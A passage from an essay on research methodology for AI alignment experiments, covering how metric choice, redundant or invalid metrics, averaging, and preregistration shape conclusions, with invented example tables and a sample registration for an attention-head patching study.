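Schaeffer and colleagues applied each metric within models, between the models' average answers, and to all the answers together. With 12 topics, this gave 108 comparisons for each rewording of the prompt. Each of the five rewordings beat the plain prompt in between 79.6% and 91.7% of its comparisons. Because the comparisons reuse the same 12 topics, the researchers based their significance tests on topics rather than treating all 108 as independent.

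The metrics agreed within models and on the combined answers. Between models, effective rank rose by 7% to 26%, but Rao's Q fell by 3% to 12% for four of the five rewordings. The reason is geometric. In this comparison each model's average answer is an arrow of length 1, and

Rao's Q = 1 − (length of the average arrow)².

Suppose four arrows of length 1 all tilt 25° away from a central line. If two tilt left and two tilt right, the average arrow has length cos 25° = 0.906, so Rao's Q is 0.18, and the arrows vary in one direction. If they tilt left, right, up and down instead, the average arrow and Rao's Q are unchanged, but the arrows now vary in two directions and the effective rank doubles. Similarly, the rewordings left the models' average answers about as close together overall but made them differ in more ways.

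This explains the exception, but the agreement among the other results is weaker evidence than 108 independent comparisons would be. All three metrics use the same embeddings, and they ranked the prompts almost identically both within models and on the combined answers, with correlations of at least 0.83. As a separate check, a language model read the answers and grouped them by idea. For two of the rewordings, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, though the most common idea's share of the answers that the model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The rewordings clearly made the embeddings more varied, but the evidence that they produced more ideas is weak.

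### A table for several metrics

A full specification curve is not always practical, and researchers usually need a compact way to report a few important metrics. Suppose researchers compare two training methods, A and B. Before collecting any data, they choose harmful compliance as the *primary metric*, the one they will base their main conclusion on. They train ten models with each method, starting from different random seeds, and score all 20 on the same requests.

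| Metric | Method A | Method B | B minus A (95% interval) | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (primary) | 8.0% | 5.0% | −3.0 points (−4.9 to −1.1) | B |
| Over-refusal | 6.0% | 11.0% | +5.0 points (+2.7 to +7.3) | A |
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | 55.0% | 52.0% | −3.0 points (−6.8 to +0.8) | Unclear |
| Expert-rated harmlessness (−2 to +2) | 1.20 | 1.45 | +0.25 (+0.06 to +0.44) | B |

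The intervals are based on the variation between training runs. If scores among models trained with the same method have a standard deviation of *s*, the interval is the difference plus or minus 2.10 × *s* × √(2/10). For harmful compliance, *s* is 2 points, which gives ±1.9. An interval based on thousands of individual answers could be much narrower, but it would not account for the chance that a new training run gives a different result.

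A second table gives the correlations between metrics across the 20 models. The researchers first subtract each method's average, because otherwise the difference between the methods would itself create a correlation.

| | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | −0.50 | | |
| Win rate | +0.20 | −0.60 | |
| Rated harmlessness | −0.85 | +0.45 | −0.15 |

With only 20 models these correlations are rough. The 95% interval for −0.50 runs from about −0.78 to −0.06.

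Method B does better on the primary metric, but it also refuses more legitimate requests and may produce answers that people like less. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, the two methods would tie because the metrics disagree. That rule suits different ways of scoring the same construct. These metrics measure different constructs, so it would be wrong to call the methods tied when B is safer but less helpful.

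### Duplicate metrics

Readers who count rows in the first table will find two metrics in favour of B and one in favour of A. But harmful compliance and rated harmlessness have a correlation of −0.85, so they largely reflect the same answers and the second adds little independent support. If *k* metrics have equal noise and every pair has a correlation of *r*, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as averaging

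*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent metrics would. Ten metrics with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones.

Redundant specifications can badly distort a specification curve. Suppose a curve includes 21 cut-offs on one judge's scores, from 20 to 40, and one expert rating. If the judge favours B at every cut-off and the experts favour A, 95% of the specifications support B, although the evidence is one judge against one group of experts. Simonsohn and colleagues therefore require specifications to be non-redundant. Researchers can group the results by construct and by source of judgement, and report the spread within each group. They can sometimes prove that a specification is redundant. For example, Lu and colleagues show that renaming the labels in both an answer key and the predictions never changes accuracy.

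High correlation does not make two metrics interchangeable, however. Domingues and colleagues found many ranking reversals between two misalignment measures that were strongly correlated.

### Invalid metrics

Adding poor metrics can hide a real effect. Suppose six valid metrics each show an improvement of 10 points, and a cautious researcher adds six that cannot detect it, perhaps because the scores are already at the bottom of the scale. The median improvement falls from 10 points to 5, and the share of metrics showing any improvement falls from 100% to 50%. The finding now looks fragile, though the results on the original six metrics have not changed.

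Poor metrics can also create disagreement. If Gringras had treated keyword search and the judge as equally defensible, a fall of 28.6 points and no change would have looked like two ends of a reasonable range. Gringras had reason to prefer the judge, which agreed with a second judge model on 94.7% of the responses checked (a kappa of 0.86) but much less with keyword search (a kappa of 0.35). Human labels would have been stronger evidence.

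Excluding metrics gives researchers another way to influence the result. Linde and colleagues point out that choosing which specifications are important enough to include is itself a researcher degree of freedom, and they recommend registering the choice in advance. If researchers later find that a metric is faulty, they can justify removing it with evidence that doesn't depend on which method it favoured, such as its error rate against human labels. Reporting the excluded result separately lets readers check whether the exclusion changed the conclusion.

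### Averages across constructs

Averaging all the metrics can hide a decision that developers have to make about how much each kind of error matters. In the invented comparison, method A gives non-harmful responses to 92% of harmful requests and accepts 94% of legitimate ones, for an average of 93%. Method B's figures are 95% and 89%, for an average of 92%. Like Youden's J, the average treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. If harmful answers count twice as much as unnecessary refusals, B scores higher. Reporting the metrics in separate rows lets developers apply their own weights.

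Gringras estimated how reliable a combined safety score would be. The reliability coefficient is 1 if models would keep their relative positions on other benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 if their positions would be unpredictable. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.88. With only five models, the interval is too wide to show that a combined score is useless, but the result gives developers no good reason to rely on one.

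Averaging over models can also hide opposite effects. On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by 0.4 percentage points, but the share fell by 16.8 points for Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

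## Fixing the metric before the experiment

Even a researcher who reports 40 analyses has chosen which 40 to run, perhaps after seeing some results. Preregistration limits this choice. Before collecting data, the researcher files the plan with a registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which records the date. Readers of the paper can then check which analyses the researcher planned and which came later.

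A *registered report* is a stricter version, in which a journal accepts a study before its results exist. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, describes two stages:

1. The authors submit their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. If the reviewers and editor approve, the journal promises to publish the study (*in-principle acceptance*).
2. The authors run the study and submit the full paper. The journal publishes it whatever the results, provided that the authors followed the plan.

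In a registered report, researchers can add unplanned analyses at the second stage, but even minor changes to the plan need the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have adopted it. Researchers with a guaranteed publication have much less reason to prefer the metric that shows an effect.

### Evidence from other sciences

If researchers leave out failed analyses, a field's papers will contain too many positive results, so preregistration should lower the share of results that are positive. In psychology, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones without preregistration, and also described three earlier comparisons. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 sports science papers, and *Registered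 reports* covers 60 papers in parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy.

| Positive results in | Registered in advance | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, registered reports only | 44% | 96% |
| Parapsychology, registered reports only | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Psychology, both kinds of registration, first study | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, both kinds of registration, second study | 48% | 66% |
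| Sports science, preregistered studies | 45% | 56% |
| Psychology, matched preregistered studies | 69% | 68% |

The parapsychology result is the easiest to interpret. If telepathy does not exist, about 5% of tests should still come out significant by chance. The 8.4% rate in registered reports is compatible with that (95% interval 4.0% to 16.8%), but the 28.4% rate in the other papers is not.

The first row compares 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary articles. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites this comparison as evidence that registered reports eliminate publication bias. That claim is too strong because researchers choose whether to use the format, and they may choose it more often for doubtful hypotheses. This would lower the share of positive results even if reporting did not change.

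Ordinary preregistration has weaker support, since the matched comparison found no difference. The preregistered studies in that comparison did have larger samples (a median of 216 people, against 116), and more of them justified the sample size with a power analysis (55%, against 23%). Van den Akker and colleagues point out that people who preregister may be more conscientious, so neither the similarities nor the differences in the table show what preregistration causes.

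These comparisons also depend on an outcome metric. The 96% in the first row is based on only the first hypothesis in each paper, with partial support counted as positive. The 68% in the last row is based on every test in the results section except checks and exploratory tests.

Preregistration also does little if authors depart from the plan without saying so. Clinical trials have the longest record of this, because the law often requires their registration. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* found that 33.4% of 389 trials had changed a primary outcome by the time of publication, and *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of earlier studies, gives a median of 31%. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found changes in 49% of the trials it covered. In a fifth of those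 cases, only the outcome's time frame or metric changed. Only 15% of the reports with a switch gave a reason for it. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different one or none.

A plan can also be so vague that no analysis would violate it. Bakker argues that a registration should cover every choice, allow only one reading of each, and rule out anything else. She and her colleagues scored psychology registrations on this standard from 0 to 3. The median score was 0.81 for those written on a detailed form and 0.57 for those written on an open form, and the highest score was 1.47. A plan to "measure harmful responses with a judge model" would score badly because it doesn't specify the prompt, the cut-off or the treatment of refusals.

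### Forms for AI experiments

Vaccaro proposes a detailed form for experiments with AI agents. She has in mind studies that treat language models as participants, for example in negotiations, but the fields suit most behavioural alignment experiments:

- Primary outcome: the variable, the statistical test, and the rule for interpreting the result, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect.
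- Judge: the exact model version, the full prompt, and what happens if judges disagree or a judge refuses to answer.
- Refused or malformed outputs: whether to drop them, retry, fill in a value or count them as a category of their own.
- Pilot history: how many prompts and models the researcher tried, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses.
- Status of each analysis: *confirmatory* if it tests a hypothesis stated in advance, *exploratory* if it looks for new ones.

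The pilot history matters because a researcher who tried fifteen prompts may have registered the one that happened to produce the expected pattern. Vaccaro doesn't consider this misconduct, since developing a prompt is ordinary work, but readers need to know about it. Her form also lets researchers plan in stages, as long as they write the rule for each stage beforehand. One of her examples is to switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. A patching study could set a similar rule for its metric, such as dropping probability as a measure if the correct answer starts below 5%.

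*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shorter, two-part form for researchers who train models to predict outcomes. They complete the first part before training, registering the question, the data, the baselines and the metric, including any cut-off. They complete the second part after training but before using the test data. In it, they register the finished model, state whether anyone has already accessed the test data, and record any changes to the first part.

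The two-part form lets the researcher change the metric after seeing results on the development data. Under Vaccaro's form, a change that no earlier rule covers counts as a deviation, which the researcher must disclose and justify. The two-part form is more realistic for work on a new training method, where problems with a judge often appear only once there are answers to read. But it lets in some of the bias that preregistration should keep out, because the researcher may switch to whichever metric favours the new method.

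Six PhD students tried the form on a 90-minute task, predicting depression in teenagers from a survey. Five saw benefits in it. All six named standard metrics, but some forgot to state how they would average over categories, and one needed a reminder to specify how they would convert a rating into a yes or no. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three described steps that involved going back to the test data. Six students are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, but these students regularly build predictive models.

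### A sample registration for a patching study

Suppose a pilot study suggests that attention head 14.3 in a 24-layer model works against the correct name in sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A registration for the follow-up study could look like this (the study and its numbers are invented).

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Head 14.3 shifts the model's preference from the correct name towards the wrong one. |
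| Materials | One fixed model checkpoint. 500 new prompt pairs, 25 from each of 20 sentence templates. Corrupt each prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", then patch the clean activation into the corrupted run. |
| Pilot history | 60 prompt pairs, two ways of corrupting them, three metrics. The head looked harmful under logit difference and log probability, but not under probability. |
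| Primary metric | Normalised logit difference, because the hypothesis concerns the choice between two names and the metric has no floor. |
| Order of averaging | Average the logit differences over all 500 pairs, then divide. Keep every pair. Also report the average of the 500 separate ratios. |
| Secondary metrics | Probability and log probability of the correct name, KL divergence from the clean output, and the change in each name's logit. |
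| Detection threshold | An effect of −0.05 or lower, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. Calculate the interval by resampling templates. |
| Result against the hypothesis | The whole interval lies above −0.05. Any remaining result is inconclusive. |

An effect of −0.08 (−0.11 to −0.05) would support the hypothesis. An effect of −0.02 (−0.03 to −0.01), though statistically significant, would count against it because even the largest plausible effect is smaller than the minimum the researcher said would matter. An effect of −0.04 (−0.09 to +0.01) would be inconclusive.

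The threshold is a fixed size so that researchers can check it in advance. Zhang and Nanda's two-standard-deviation threshold depends on how much all the other heads vary, and can turn out to be unreachable.

The registration should also state what the researcher will conclude if the metrics disagree:

- Logit difference passes but probability barely moves: the conclusion stands. The correct name had a probability of about 3% in the pilot's corrupted runs, so it had little room to fall.
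- Logit difference passes but the correct name's logit does not fall: the head promotes the wrong name, and the paper must not claim that it suppresses the correct one.
- Logit difference passes but KL divergence shows the output moving closer to the clean run: the paper limits its claim to the choice between the two names.
- Logit difference fails and another metric shows an effect: the hypothesis has no support, and the other result is exploratory.
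- The two orders of averaging give opposite signs: the paper reports that the effect is inconsistent across prompts and makes no general claim.

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) tested whether the format of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. Its registration went further by including the exact sentence to publish under each possible verdict. Both hypotheses failed the registered rule for support, so the paper reports the joint claim as unsupported. It also reports that one effect shrank about tenfold when the analysis used ranks, which put it below the registered minimum size. Without these constraints, the paper could have presented only the larger figure.

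*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an interpretability study, argues for numerical thresholds because a claim that misses one has failed in a specific way, and researchers can't quietly replace it with a weaker claim. The paper credits its thresholds with exposing a problem in attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Late in training, the approximation's scores were negatively correlated with the patching effects they were supposed to estimate.

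### Running first and registering afterwards

Horton and colleagues, who use language models as simulated participants in economics experiments, argued in 2023 that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is why preregistration is needed, because nothing else limits how many versions a researcher tries. She compares such experiments to systematic reviews, where researchers still register their plans even though re-analysing published studies costs almost nothing.

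A practical problem remains after her reply, because a researcher can try 50 set-ups in an afternoon, register the one that worked, and run it again. If the second run uses fresh prompts or newly sampled answers, it tests whether the first result was luck, but not whether the effect extends beyond the most favourable of the 50 set-ups. At temperature 0 with the same prompts, the second run tests neither, because it mostly repeats the first.

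Late registration is common even in medicine. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, 92 of 559 trials were registered after the study was complete. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found retrospective registration in 49 of 101 trials. Investigators could detect late registration because trials have documented dates, whereas a short run on a laptop may leave no public record. Vaccaro's form asks researchers to attest that data collection has not begun, which makes a false statement riskier but does not prevent one.

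Some recent papers disclose which results were already known when the study was planned. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states that its authors had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks when they registered. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that its third study followed two others with known results. Its authors froze the plan and recorded a digital fingerprint of every script, so that the analysis stops if a script changes. But the repository is private, and whoever makes a commit can set its date, so outsiders cannot yet verify when the plan was frozen. An independent timestamp, which the study of written theories obtained, solves that problem with little effort.

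### Choosing a favourable metric in advance

Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that even researchers who follow a perfect registration exactly can choose a promising approach before they register. He calls this *pre-hacking*. Results often depend on small choices of design and analysis, and experienced researchers know roughly which choices favour which result. Journals reward results that differ from earlier ones, so a field can fill up with carefully preregistered studies that contradict each other.

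In alignment research, the direction in which a metric errs is often predictable, so even a metric fixed in advance can favor a particular conclusion. In the comparison of jailbreaks by Nguyen and colleagues, translation attacks looked strongest under keyword matching and weakest under a rubric judge. If one team registered keyword matching and another registered the rubric judge, both could follow their plans exactly and still publish opposite conclusions about the same attack.

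Maziarz supports his premises with evidence that analytic choices change results and that early replications tend to contradict first findings. He does not measure how often researchers pre-hack, so the size of the problem is unknown. Even if his objection holds, registration still controls the false-positive rate of a single study.

A partial answer is to register several metrics with a rule for combining them. Vaccaro suggests registering a whole set of models, prompts and settings, and Maziarz himself lists multiverse analysis among the alternatives. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of small language models, registered such a rule, requiring an effect to reach significance in all nine cells of a grid of training set-ups. Somebody still has to choose the set, and registered reports have an advantage here because a reviewer can object to a metric such as keyword matching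 while the authors can still change it.

### Exploration, changing models and bad metrics

Many useful findings are unexpected, and a researcher exploring a model's internals cannot list in advance what might turn up. Vaccaro says preregistration allows for this, because the researcher can report an unexpected finding as exploratory and register a second study to confirm it. One student in Hofman and colleagues' trial worried that the form would have blocked his or her earlier work on transformers, then realised that the work was exploratory and didn't need the form. There is also some evidence that registration doesn't make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with similar ordinary papers, rating the registered reports higher on rigour and finding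 no difference in novelty or creativity.

A company can also change or withdraw a commercial model between registration and experiment. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version and access date and archiving all inputs and outputs. Others can then rescore the answers even if the tested model is withdrawn. When a commercial model serves as the judge, researchers can name a replacement in the registration and commit to having both judges score a shared sample if they switch partway through.

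Registering a metric does not make it valid. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher can register a poor proxy for real success. Following such a plan faithfully produces a wrong answer, even if every step is documented. Researchers can reduce this risk by registering a validity check alongside the metric. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* set a target of 0.7 for the agreement (Cohen's kappa) needed to validate its judge model, and reports that the judge missed it. A stricter registration would also state that the researchers will withdraw the main conclusion if the check fails.

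If a flaw appears only after the results are in, the researcher can report both the registered analysis and the corrected one. Van den Akker and colleagues did this in their own preregistered study. They realised too late that including hypotheses predicting no effect made their comparison unfair, so they removed those hypotheses but also reported the result with them included. The p-value was 0.96 in one analysis and 0.98 in the other, so the correction did not change the conclusion.

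### New data and new models as an alternative

Machine learning researchers guard against lucky results by testing on data that played no part in development. They can guard against a lucky choice of metric in the same way. Suppose a researcher tests a useless training method on ten independent metrics, each with a 5% false positive rate. The chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, but whichever metric the researcher then picks has only a 5% chance of a false positive on fresh data. The fresh data has to come from new training runs, not just more answers from the same models.

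Testing on held-out data cannot correct for a metric that makes a method look better than it is. Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares was almost 100% accurate, mainly because very few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of shares from the same data explained only about 35% of the variation. Both results could hold up on new posts, and a researcher who tried both might publish only the first.

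The two methods therefore work best together. A researcher can explore freely on some prompts and models, register the metric, and then test once on the rest. Because companies release new models every few months, alignment researchers can also register a metric and a prediction before a model's release. Readers then don't have to trust that the researcher registered before running the experiment, since the model wasn't yet available. The drawback is that a failed prediction may mean only that the new model differs from the old ones.

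### Registration in alignment research

Alignment research has no registry of its own for planned experiments. The forum post *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposed one, linked to a venue that would guarantee publication whatever the result. Researchers could then avoid repeating each other's failures, and automated researchers might one day use thousands of small negative results to forecast how AI systems behave. But its author concluded that the idea was probably not worthwhile. Competent reviewers have better uses for their time, much safety work is private, and readers learn little from a failed experiment unless they trust that it was done well. A public list of plans could also draw attention to dangerous research. The post suggests small grants for writing up negative results as a cheaper option.

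Those costs come mostly from reviewing and publishing results. To fix a metric in advance, researchers need only a dated document, which they can file for free in an existing general registry and keep private until the paper appears.

The new Alignment Journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It welcomes negative results, but its scope is mainly theoretical. It will usually reject evaluations of model behaviour, interpretability findings and jailbreak results without review unless they include a theoretical or conceptual advance. It plans to pay reviewers and have a reviewer write a public summary of each paper, but its policies do not mention registered reports. This hardly matters for proofs, since a proof is correct or not regardless of what its author tried first. For experimenters, it means the journal, as planned, offers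 no way to have a metric approved before they know the result.

Individual researchers have started to register their plans anyway. Gringras's study of scaffolds is the clearest example in safety, and readers can see where it departed from its plan because the plan was registered. In interpretability, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines how researchers score automatically written explanations of what neurons do. After a pilot on 40 neurons, the study set the wording of three possible outcomes before extending the test to 400, and ruled out later exclusions or changes in how scores were pooled. The main difference it tested was significant. Two other registered questions ended as "not shown" and "not resolved", and the paper lists the parts that were not registered.

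*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the internal representations of language and vision models, lists every registered prediction with its outcome. If a clear trend misses its registered threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend, so that readers don't take the failure to mean there was no trend.
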